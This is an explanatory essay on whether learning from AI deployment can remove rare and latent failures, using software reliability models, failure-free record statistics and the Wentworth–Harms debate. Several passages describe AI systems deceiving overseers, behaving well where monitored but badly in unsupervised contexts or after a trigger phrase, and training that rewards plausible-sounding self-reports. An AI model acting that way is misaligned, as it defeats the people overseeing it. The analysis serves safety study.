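# Why learning from deployment can fix visible AI failures and leave rare and latent ones in place

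## Learning from release, and the security objection to it

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in stages and using what developers learn from real use to correct them and prepare the next ones. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made this a stated policy and defends it as a safety method as well as a way to get products to people. Most software improves in a similar way, with users reporting problems and engineers fixing them. Its critics come largely from computer security and from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They accept that developers fix many problems this way, but they worry about flaws that rarely cause trouble, or cause trouble nobody recognises, because developers then have nothing to work from. A product could therefore improve visibly for years while its worst flaws remain.

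### The case for learning from release

In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared malicious use. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), called the fear misplaced but credited the episode with leading the company to iterative deployment.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had set out this reasoning by early 2023. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted to avoid having only one chance to get such a system right, so it planned to release weaker versions first and learn from them while the stakes were still fairly low. It added that most expert predictions had been wrong so far, which made it very difficult to plan without real-world experience.

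OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, gives a fuller argument that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." OpenAI now saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If so, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one, and a society that encounters each system as it appears has time to adjust before the next. At the time of GPT-2, the company had instead expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. In that case, developers could learn little from the toy systems and should treat current models with more caution than they appear to need.

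OpenAI qualified this argument, warning that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. It listed testing before release and layered safeguards alongside learning from use. It also said it might limit a model to trusted users, or release only tools the model had built, if the model's risks outweighed its benefits. Critics still disputed the premises. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked what "continuous" was supposed to mean. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history.

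In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a friendlier critic, accepted the policy for present models, provided developers also use it to work out when to stop. He thought developers could responsibly move faster with closed releases than with open ones, because closed releases give them better options if something goes wrong. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

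OpenAI's position has since changed. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), expected further jumps in capability and wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Later the same month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward) continues, which requires an argument about safety before there is any public use to learn from. The stages have also become more formal. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, models pass from sandboxed research to closely monitored use inside the company, and only then to the public.

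### Six steps from failure to repair

Suppose a calendar app creates yearly reminders by keeping the day and month and adding one to the year. The code contains a fault, because 29 February plus one year is usually a date that does not exist. The fault has no effect until a trigger, here a reminder dated 29 February, causes a failure, which means the app behaves wrongly. Until then the fault is latent. If the app crashes, the user knows at once. If it silently drops the reminder, she may miss an anniversary a year later and blame her own memory, and the fault stays latent even though it has done some harm.

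For real use to get rid of a fault like this, six things have to happen in order.

1. The failure occurs. The usage distribution, meaning the mix of inputs and circumstances the system meets in real use, has to include the trigger.
2. Someone notices. The result must look wrong to a person, or set off a monitoring program, and that takes some idea of what the right result would have been.
3. Someone reports it. Users need a channel and a reason to bother. An attacker who finds the fault has a reason to keep quiet.
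4. Developers diagnose it. They need enough of a record to reproduce the failure, and they have to trace it to the general fault (the way the app adds years) and not only to the date in the complaint.
5. Developers repair it. In the calendar app this means changing a line of code. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, with no such line to change, so developers usually retrain the model on examples or put a filter around it.
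6. Developers check the repair. They have to supply the trigger again, along with its relatives (2100 will not be a leap year), and make sure the failure has gone and has not merely become harder to see.

If each step succeeds nine times in ten, given that the one before it did, the whole sequence succeeds 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the time. But a frequent failure has many more chances than a rare one to get through the early steps. If a failure occurs *N* times and each occurrence has a chance *q* of being both noticed and reported, developers can expect *Nq* reports. With *q* at one in a thousand, a failure that happens a million times produces about a thousand reports, so developers hear about it even though few users notice and report it. At the same reporting rate, a failure that happens ten times has a 99% chance of producing no reports.

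OpenAI described one complete pass through these steps in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests from the incidents, improved the model's training and added monitoring. It then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, and restored limited access. OpenAI took the episode as support for iterative deployment because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that seems right. But the conditions were close to ideal, because access was limited and the company was monitoring the model and could pause everything.

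### The security mindset

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier named the opposing habit of thought the security mindset. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalled opening a toy ant farm that contained no ants, only a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the company to send them to. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, while Schneier was interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. He argued that engineers think about how to make things work, whereas security people think about how to make them fail. He also described a car owner who collected her car after a service by giving only her surname. Most customers would be pleased with that, but the dealership could serve pleased customers for years without learning what happens when a thief gives the surname.

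In comments on the essay, several readers objected that good engineers study failure all the time. One commenter replied that engineers mostly study failures nobody intended, such as those caused by floods and lightning, while security people study failures that someone caused deliberately. The same commenter granted that natural accidents are often far more likely than malice, so engineers' priorities may be better in practice. Both points apply to AI, because ordinary errors could cause most of the harm on a given day, while the worst harm could come from a failure someone caused deliberately.

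Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, used numbers to illustrate the difference between ordinary use and attack in a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). A program that takes one kilobyte of input has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, only one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is bad, and someone trying a billion random inputs a second would not expect to hit one before the end of the universe. An adversary who understands the program can search for bad inputs deliberately, and may find one in an afternoon. So a fault can be latent for all practical purposes under ordinary use and still be easy for an attacker to find.

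Yudkowsky calls imagining attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia", and considers it the easier half of the skill, the other half being to doubt one's own assumptions. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the password file, so she encrypts the file and hides the key. She is still assuming that the thief cannot get both the file and the key. The better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse, so it matters much less who reads the file.

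The difference shows in how people respond to a failure report. If a strange input crashes an operating system, someone with ordinary paranoia ranks the crash against other problems and may decide it can wait. Someone with the deeper habit takes the crash as proof that her beliefs about the code were false, and she wants to know what else she has wrong. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* by the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten. Companies sent automated email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com and assumed that replies went nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving them, including bank account statements.

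Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to work this way as well. They should build a system to stop and wait for approval after a set amount of self-improvement, however quickly it happens, so that they don't have to guess the speed in advance. By that standard, a safety plan should try not to assume that progress will be continuous.

One reader offered PayPal as a counterexample. The company did not foresee its problem with fraud, and it prospered largely because it became good at fighting it. The example is fair and shows that people can learn from attackers while a product is in use. It presumably helped that fraud against a payments company shows up as missing money, and that no single theft was large enough to end the business.

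### Wentworth's argument

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) turned the worry into a general argument about AI. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. In most technical fields people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again, and this works as long as they can see the problems.
2. If the same method is enough for AI alignment, humanity probably survives.
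3. So the futures in which AI kills everyone are mostly futures in which the method breaks down somewhere.
4. Anyone who wants to reduce the risk should therefore concentrate on the ways it can break down.

This argument is about where to spend effort. It would hold even if a breakdown were unlikely, so any reason to expect one has to come from the examples. Wentworth mentions two familiar possibilities, a sudden leap in capability and an AI that behaves well to deceive its overseers, but spends most of the essay on more mundane ones.

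In one of them, a software executive, tired of errors, pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers soon learn to stop their programs from issuing messages, so the software fails silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same structure. In this standard method, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers they rate highly. This fixes some problems, but it also favours mistakes that the raters systematically overlook.

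Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol. Lead made engines run more smoothly, and the damage to people was slow and hard to see. A test would have had to run for decades on a large population to reveal the damage, and he points out that this is what happened. A commenter replied that the makers knew lead was harmful and sold it for profit. If so, the example fits Wentworth's argument less well, because part of the failure came at the repair step, when people who had been warned kept selling it. The example still illustrates slow harm across a whole population, which no laboratory trial of an engine would have shown.

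Wentworth also answers the objection that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time and humanity is still here. He says that wiping out humanity was hard with twentieth-century technology. Another commenter argued instead that organisations that hide too much go bankrupt or lose elections, and their members move to healthier ones. This does correct problems, but it depends on the damage staying within one organisation.

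### Does iteration either work or fail?

One commenter objected that Wentworth had set up a false dichotomy between iteration working and failing. The commenter argued that iteration can work to any degree, with some threshold above which humanity survives, and that a method like RLHF, which fixes some problems and hides others, might improve it enough to reach that threshold. Wentworth answered that customers and engineers will fix the easily noticed problems anyway, so extra research on RLHF would matter only in the narrow range of cases where those fixes fall just short. He thought iteration would almost certainly fail. The commenter thought the range was wide, and that in much of it later success depends on early research into specific failures.

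A further comment, which Wentworth accepted, shifted the focus from speed to reversibility. Trial and error may eventually reach a solution, but nothing guarantees that it will do so in the tries available before an irreversible catastrophe. This argument holds even without a sudden leap in capability, as long as the number of tries is limited.

Three years later Max Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, tried to imagine the most favourable case, in which a very careful team starts with an AI that is roughly corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, and tries to improve it step by step. Harms thought that attempting this with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail, but that no one could know it would fail. He grouped Wentworth's problems into three and guessed a 25% chance of disaster from a jump in capability, 50% from deception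 and 70% from confusion about the goal. That leaves a 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%, chance of success. He admitted that the figures are intuitions. Multiplying them also treats the three dangers as independent.

Wentworth responded that training can reward a system for reports that sound like honest self-examination, but cannot reward the self-examination separately from the reports. Harms had asked whether plenty of fields with equally nasty problems make progress anyway. Wentworth said they mostly don't unless they have something like market feedback, which works where a fair share of consumers can recognise a problem when they encounter it.

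Iteration seems to work better on some faults than on others, and Wentworth's remark about consumers helps show which ones survive release. The same developer can be very good at removing visible failures, the ones frequent and conspicuous enough for people to notice and report, and make no progress on others.

### Failures that could escape

Some failures are so improbable per use that a trial release may never produce one, although they may still happen often across billions of uses. Others, like the dropped reminder, happen every day without anyone noticing, because a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one and the user asked because she did not know the answer. A model may also behave well wherever developers look and badly in some particular context, such as a long unsupervised task or a conversation containing a certain phrase. When attackers are searching for failures, the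 failure rate under ordinary use is a poor guide to the risk, because attackers choose the inputs and don't want to report what they find.

The remaining kind of failure depends on abilities or permissions that models do not yet have. An assistant with flawed judgement about payments cannot send money to the wrong account until somebody connects it to a bank. Before then, developers could watch it for years without seeing the failure, even with perfect monitoring and diligent users.

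## What fixing visible faults does to the faults that remain

Since the early 1970s, engineers have built mathematical models of reliability growth, the improvement in software as people use it and developers repair it (Lyu, *Software Reliability Theory*, 2002). The basic model helps explain how a system can become far more reliable while keeping most of its faults.

### Which faults survive

Suppose fault *i* causes a failure with probability *rᵢ* on each use, and the usage distribution stays the same. Suppose also that developers notice every failure and immediately remove the fault behind it without affecting anything else. The fault then survives *n* uses only if it causes no failure in any of them, which has probability (1 − *rᵢ*)ⁿ, or approximately exp(−*rᵢn*) when *rᵢ* is small.

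A fault can cause failures only while it survives, so on average it adds *rᵢ* exp(−*rᵢn*) to the failure rate after *n* uses. Adding up all the faults gives the expected failure rate of the whole system:

*R*(*n*) = Σ *rᵢ* exp(−*rᵢn*)

Learning from deployment removes frequent faults first. A fault that causes a failure once in 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of remaining after 10,000 uses, but only about one chance in 22,000 of remaining after 100,000. A fault that causes a failure once in a billion uses will almost certainly remain even after 100,000.

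A hypothetical system has 10 faults that each cause a failure once in 10,000 uses, 100 that each do so once in a million, and 1,000 that each do so once in a billion.

| Each fault causes a failure | Faults at release | Faults after a million uses | Failures per million uses at release | Failures per million uses afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| once in 10,000 uses | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| once in a million uses | 100 | 37 | 100 | 37 |
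| once in a billion uses | 1,000 | 999 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1,110 | 1,036 | 1,101 | 38 |

After a million uses, developers have repaired about 74 faults and cut the failure rate about 29-fold, but about 93% of the faults remain. CSIAC's *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing* (2013), from a US Defense Department information centre, describes a measure of maturity based on the share of the original failure rate that comes from faults already observed. That share is about 97% here, so the system would look nearly finished.

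If all failures are about equally bad, the 97% drop in the failure rate is the right measure of progress, and a thousand faults that together cause one failure in a million uses matter little. But suppose each of those rarest failures does a million times as much harm as any other. If an ordinary failure counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm per million uses falls only 0.2%, from 1,001,100 units to about 999,000, while the failure rate falls 29-fold. The developers would also have a 37% chance of getting through the million uses without one of these disasters, and so without any direct sign that the faults exist.

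More use does help eventually. After a billion uses, about 368 of the rarest faults remain and the expected harm has fallen by 63%. But in this model developers remove a fault only after it first causes a failure, so the system would have had about 632 disasters by then. However good the developers are, learning from a failure can only prevent later ones, so it is little help when even one failure is unacceptable.

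Developers also can't tell from the falling failure rate how many rare faults remain. Under the assumptions above, the expected rate always falls, but more and more slowly. Miller (1991), in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, reported that virtually any curve of this general shape could come from some collection of faults. He concluded that nobody can justify forecasts based on a single family of curves. In the example, removing all thousand of the rarest faults would change the failure rate by less than 0.1% at release and by less than 3% after a million uses, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

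### The spread of failure rates at IBM

Real software, like the invented example, has a few frequent faults and many rare ones. Edward Adams of IBM published the classic data in 1984, from several years of failure reports on nine of the company's most widely used products. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, sorted the faults in his data into eight groups by how often a user would meet the resulting failure. The rarest group, in which each fault caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use, contained a third of the faults. Together with the next rarest, it accounted for 61.6% of the fixes but only 2.9% of the failures that a typical user would see. Fixes for the most frequent failures made up 1.4% of all fixes and dealt with 53.7% of the failures. The pattern hardly varied across the nine products.

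A failure that one user meets every 5,000 years will occur about once a year in a product running at 5,000 sites, so IBM received reports of faults that almost none of its customers would ever encounter. Adams asked whether customers should install the fixes for such faults in advance, since installing a fix takes work and the fix may contain a new mistake. He found that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a fairly small number of frequent faults, which users discovered early in a product's life. For most faults discovered after hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical customer would do better to wait until the fault caused trouble and fix it then.

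Adams measured the benefit of a fix by the number of problems it prevented, so the advice was sensible for a customer whose failures were all about equally serious. It doesn't apply to a customer who cannot tolerate even a first failure.

### A limit on the remaining failure rate

Reliability growth also comes with a guarantee, which Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, derived as follows. After an amount of use *t*, one fault adds *r* exp(−*rt*) to the expected failure rate. If *r* is very small, the fault hardly matters. If *r* is large, developers have almost certainly removed it. The worst case lies in between, and differentiating with respect to *r* locates it:

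d/d*r* [*r* exp(−*rt*)] = (1 − *rt*) exp(−*rt*) = 0, so *r* = 1/*t*

Each fault can contribute at most 1/(e*t*) to the expected failure rate, so a system that started with *N* faults has an expected failure rate of at most *N*/(e*t*).

This limit requires an estimate of how many faults there were, but no knowledge of their individual rates, and it holds even if nobody has yet seen a failure. In the example, it is 408 failures per million uses, about 11 times the true figure of 38. It applies only to an average, though. After time *t*, a single fault with the worst possible rate, 1/*t*, has a 63% chance of being gone and a 37% chance of still causing failures at that full rate.

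Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, compared the bound with field data from a commercial teleswitch, a remotely controlled switching device, setting *N* at 1.5 times the number of faults found. The device's reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use. Bishop suspected that it had moved from field trials into full operation, which changed the usage distribution so that the bound no longer applied. Bloomfield and Guerra (2002), in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, wrote that the bound can be extremely pessimistic but is often within a factor of 3 to 10.

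The worst-case bound is pessimistic partly because it treats every fault as if it had the worst possible failure rate. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) argued that the branching structure of programs spreads these rates widely. A program reaches a deeply nested line of code only if every decision on the way goes the right way, and multiplying many such probabilities tends to produce a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve in the logarithm of the rate. For several IBM and Stratus operating systems, the standard deviation of that logarithm was between about 2.6 and 3.5. With a standard deviation of 3, the failure rates of the middle 95% of faults span a factor of more than 100,000. Assuming a log-normal distribution makes the bound two or three times tighter for complex software.

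The bound covers the number of failures, and a similar bound on harm is much weaker. If fault *i* does harm *hᵢ* each time it occurs, the same derivation limits the expected harm per use to Σ*hᵢ*/(e*t*). In the example with the million-fold disasters, that limit stays above the system's initial expected harm per use until about 370 million uses.

### When repairs go wrong

Developers do not notice every failure, and their repairs do not always work. Bishop and Bloomfield allowed for this by supposing that a fault causes *d* failures on average before anyone corrects it. The bound then becomes *Nd*/(e*t*), as if the system had been used only 1/*d* as much. If developers hear about one failure in a thousand, they learn as much from a million uses as they would from a thousand uses with perfect reporting. The failure rate in the example would then fall by about 9%, rather than by a factor of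 29.

Partial repairs have a similar effect. Some growth models include a fix effectiveness factor, which is the fraction of a fault's failure rate that a repair removes. If each repair in the example removed 80% of a fault's failure rate and developers had one attempt per fault, the overall failure rate would fall to slightly less than a quarter of its original value.

Repairs can also add faults. Adams warned of this, and Cobb and Mills went further, saying he had found that most of the failures he traced came from attempts to fix earlier ones. Linger wrote in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* that software products quite often reached a point where new errors appeared as fast as developers fixed old ones. Linger, Cobb and Mills were all promoting Cleanroom, a method that relies on proving code correct before running it, so they had some reason to portray ordinary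 debugging unfavourably. But even a low rate of bad repairs would matter for rare faults. The developers in the example make about 74 repairs in the first million uses, and only about one of these removes a one-in-a-billion fault. If one repair in ten introduced a new fault of that kind, the system would gain about seven of them. The failure rate would still have fallen 29-fold, but the system would contain slightly more potential disasters than at release.

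*Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) described reliability growth models as sophisticated trend fitting, which cannot capture a single failed repair or a newly introduced fault. For this reason, the UK nuclear industry treated any changed program as a new one and required its reliability to be demonstrated from scratch.

A change in how a program is used can harm its reliability as much as a bad repair. Bishop described a tiny program with two branches of equal length, where testing sends 99% of runs down one branch and 1% down the other. If users then split evenly between the branches, the bound on the failure rate rises about 17-fold, even though the code hasn't changed.

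Developers do not have to remove faults one at a time, so the basic model's assumption that they do is too pessimistic. In the calendar app, correcting the way the program adds years also prevents the failure that would have occurred in 2100. Littlewood and Strigini recommended going further and eliminating whole classes of failure, for instance with memory protection, which stops one program from corrupting another's data whatever fault it contains. Such measures also protect against faults that have never caused a failure, provided developers look for the general cause.

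### Are the worst failures also the rarest?

The example assumed that disasters were rare. If severity were unrelated to frequency, the faults that developers removed would include a proportionate share of the dangerous ones, and expected harm would fall roughly in proportion to the failure rate. Whether expected harm falls this much in real systems therefore depends largely on whether their severe failures tend to be rare.

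*Toward More Effective Testing for High Assurance Systems* (Hecht, Hecht and Wallace) describes a study of failures in the Space Shuttle's avionics software, graded from 1, for those that threatened safety, to 5. Rare events were the only identified cause of grade 1 failures, while most failures in grades 4 and 5 had other causes. The serious failures usually required two rare events to occur together. If two independent conditions each arise once in 10,000 uses, they coincide once in 100 million uses.

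Hecht and colleagues suggested that one reason for the pattern was that engineers had tested the critical parts of the software more thoroughly and had already removed the faults with common triggers. If so, the severe failures that remain have rare triggers because people look hardest for severe failures and miss the ones that are rarely triggered, not because rare failures are inherently worse. Developers could produce the same pattern in AI systems if they keep working on the most serious failures.

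Some faults may also be severe for the same reason they are rare. In a French telephone switch, the code for handling abnormal conditions was 20% smaller than the code for ordinary switching, but contributed about 2.5 times as much to the failures that brought the system down. Such code runs only after something has already gone wrong, when less is left to catch its mistakes.

The two groups of engineers drew opposite conclusions about testing. Cobb and Mills wanted testers to imitate ordinary use, because Adams's data implied that this would lengthen the average time between failures 21 times as effectively as trying to cover every path through the code. Hecht and colleagues warned that testing conditions in proportion to how often they are expected to occur would leave the handling of abnormal conditions almost untested, and could lead to disaster in a critical system. Both can be right,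 because the average time between failures doesn't measure how serious each failure is.

Another set of figures from IBM gives the optimists some support. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports that about 0.3% of the faults in nine large IBM products caused about 90% of the downtime. Fixing those few faults would have removed most of the harm, measured by downtime. But total downtime depends on both how often a system fails and how long each outage lasts, so the figure cannot show that the faults behind the worst single outages were frequent ones.

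### The case for reliability growth

Defenders of learning from use can point to very reliable systems, but the evidence of that reliability came only after very long use, and people usually need assurance about a critical system before they switch it on. Littlewood and Strigini called growth modelling one of the most successful techniques for estimating reliability, and gave examples of very reliable software. One set of control and monitoring systems had about four potentially safety-related failures per 100 million hours. AT&T's 4ESS telephone switches were down for less than two hours in 40 years, thanks to redundancy and automatic recovery as well as reliable components.

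Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, agreed that growth models can predict accurately, given enough failure data from representative use. They also described a large commercial system in which almost all the faults found before release were in modules that then almost never failed in operation. They thought engineers had probably tested those modules thoroughly and removed the faults. This is good evidence that finding and fixing faults works. But the failures in operation came from other modules, where testing had found few faults, so a low count of known faults did not show that a module was safe.

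The defenders' best argument is that a severe failure may share a fault with a milder, more common one. Suppose each one-in-a-billion disaster comes from a fault that also causes a minor failure once in 100,000 uses. Developers will then almost certainly see the minor failure within a million uses, and repairing the shared fault will also prevent the disaster. If half of the thousand disasters in the example shared faults with minor failures in this way, developers could roughly halve the expected harm in the first million uses. The chance of a disaster from that half before its faults were repaired would be about 5%.

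People with the security mindset investigate harmless failures because a minor failure can share a fault with a dangerous one. This works only if developers trace the minor failure to the shared fault. If they merely suppress the symptom, the danger remains and they no longer have the warning. Commercial priorities can also leave faults in place. Littlewood and Strigini noted that when only a few people use a function, its bugs are hard to find and economically uninteresting to fix.

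It is hard to know how many severe faults give such warnings. A failure that needs two rare events may give none if the software can handle either event alone. In an experiment sponsored by NASA, university teams wrote 20 versions of a program that had to keep measuring acceleration as its sensors failed. The programs passed slightly more than 99% of the tests in which one sensor failed. With two failed sensors, the share of failures was more than ten times as high, and with three, the programs failed most of the tests. The few failures with one failed sensor were only a faint warning and gave little idea of how badly the programs would do with three.

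### Does a neural network have separate faults?

Bishop's version of the theory assumes that each fault is in one section of code and causes failures in proportion to how often that section runs. Neural networks don't fit this assumption, because a language model uses largely the same parameters to answer a question about dates and to write a poem.

One can still define a fault as the set of requests on which the model goes wrong for a common reason. Users run into the larger and more popular sets first, so the basic pattern of reliability growth should carry over. The number of faults, *N*, is harder to determine. A model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes could count as one fault, or as one for each subject on which it happens, and the bound *N*/(e*t*) could change a thousandfold depending on the choice.

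Retraining a model to fix one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere, because it alters numbers that the model uses for many unrelated tasks. Since models generalise from examples, training on a few reported failures may also correct related ones, including rare failures that nobody has met. It can also disturb behaviour that was previously fine. Under the UK nuclear industry's rule, every retrained model would be a new program with no track record. A separate filter is more like an ordinary software repair, since it can block a known kind of bad answer without changing the model, but the model keeps its tendency to produce that answer.

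Retraining might therefore remove far more faults than the basic model predicts, or fewer. Either way, developers choose the training examples from failures they have seen or thought of, and ordinary use mostly reveals the frequent ones.

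## How much a record without failures can prove

Developers can't learn from a fault that has never caused a failure, but they may hope that long use without a failure shows the fault isn't there. A failure-free record is a number of uses or hours of operation in which nobody observed a failure of a given kind. Such a record limits how often that failure can be happening, and the limit can be worked out with simple probability.

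### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* on every use, whatever happened on the other uses. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a system would get through *n* uses without a failure less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound on the rate, and they call this shortcut the rule of three. A thousand uses without a failure give a bound of 0.3%, and a million give three in a million.

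To claim with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in N demands, engineers need about 4.6 × N demands without a failure. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a safety system that handles 4,602 demands without failing. Its engineers can claim with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. To claim less than once in a million, they would need about 4.6 million demands.

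The same formula gives the chance that a failure appears in a sample at all. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations and developers examine one million, the chance that they see it is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

Reviewers would need to examine about 30 million chatbot conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million, although it would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations. Monitoring can therefore be expected to find only failures with a frequency of at least about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of conversations that somebody checks. That number may be far smaller than the number that take place.

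### Even odds of another clean run

People usually want to know how likely a system is to keep working, and an upper bound on its failure rate answers this only indirectly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated the chance itself. They imagined an observer who starts with almost no knowledge and finds every failure rate equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the observer's belief in a rate λ is proportional to exp(−λ*t*₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the record. Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over these beliefs gives

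P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000, a 10% chance of another 9,000, and about one chance in a million of another billion. This calculation is consistent with the rule of three, since the observer ends up 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/*t*₀.

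Aviation regulators commonly require that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each with one system that just meets this standard, would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But an observer would need to see a system run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure before giving it a 50% chance of running another billion hours without one.

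The weak point is the starting assumption, which Littlewood and Strigini admitted was rather unrealistic. An engineer who has seen a team produce good software has reason to expect more of it from them. Littlewood and Strigini therefore worked out what someone would have to believe before a test of only 1,000 hours to give a program even odds of lasting a million hours after it. One such set of beliefs already gives the program a 46% chance of lasting that long. The test raises the figure to 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior beliefs.

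A good development record can supply only some of this prior confidence. If a method has produced an adequate system *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in a row, that chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system falls short. This calculation assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones and that people could tell whether those met the standard.

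Prior knowledge about whether a fault exists at all can matter a great deal. A clean record can be good evidence against frequent faults but almost no evidence against rare ones. Suppose an engineer thinks a program is equally likely to be perfect or to fail about once in 1,000 hours. After 3,000 hours without a failure, she should be about 95% sure that it is perfect. But if the alternative to perfection is a fault that causes a failure once in a billion hours, she should still be only about 50% sure after the same 3,000 hours.

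### Trying to test for a billion hours

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated testing time from the number of inputs a program handles. A flight control program that receives 10 inputs a second handles 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on that flight to one in a billion, the program can fail on no more than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. At that rate, testers running one copy at normal speed would wait 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

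Butler and Finelli then asked whether testers could reach the target faster by repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program went from failing on 98% of inputs after its first repair to failing on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Estimates for five similar programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These extrapolations generously assume that a trend fitted to a few early bugs continues to extremely low failure rates.

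Littlewood and Strigini described the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Systems that are used rarely and can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that about 16 months of testing would be enough for the same one-in-a-billion standard if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. But testers must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Developers of language models have a similar problem, because they can generate simulated conversations much faster than people can judge them.

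Faster computers have since made this kind of testing more practical. Looking back after about 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that engineers could now simulate very extensive tests, so doubts about the test itself mattered more, including whether it could reliably recognise a wrong answer. They thought their basic message still held, but objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

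Engineers can also reduce how much they need to prove. The designers of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, originally required that its software-based protection system fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues report that nuclear experts could not agree on whether the evidence supported this figure. A review then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler protection system built without software, for which engineers could claim higher reliability. Regulators accepted the weaker figure, and extensive testing after the reactor was licensed supported it.

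### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

Most AI systems do not have a clean record, since users report many kinds of failure. What developers want to know in that case is how likely the next use is to reveal a new kind. Alan Turing devised an estimate for problems of this sort while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If *N*₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in *n* uses, then

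chance that the next use shows an unseen kind ≈ *N*₁/*n*

To see why this works, suppose failure *i* has probability *rᵢ* on each use. The chance that it stays hidden for *n* uses and then appears on the next is *rᵢ*(1 − *rᵢ*)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in *n* uses is *nrᵢ*(1 − *rᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the second chance by *n* gives almost the same quantity as the first, and adding up the results for all kinds of failure gives the estimate.

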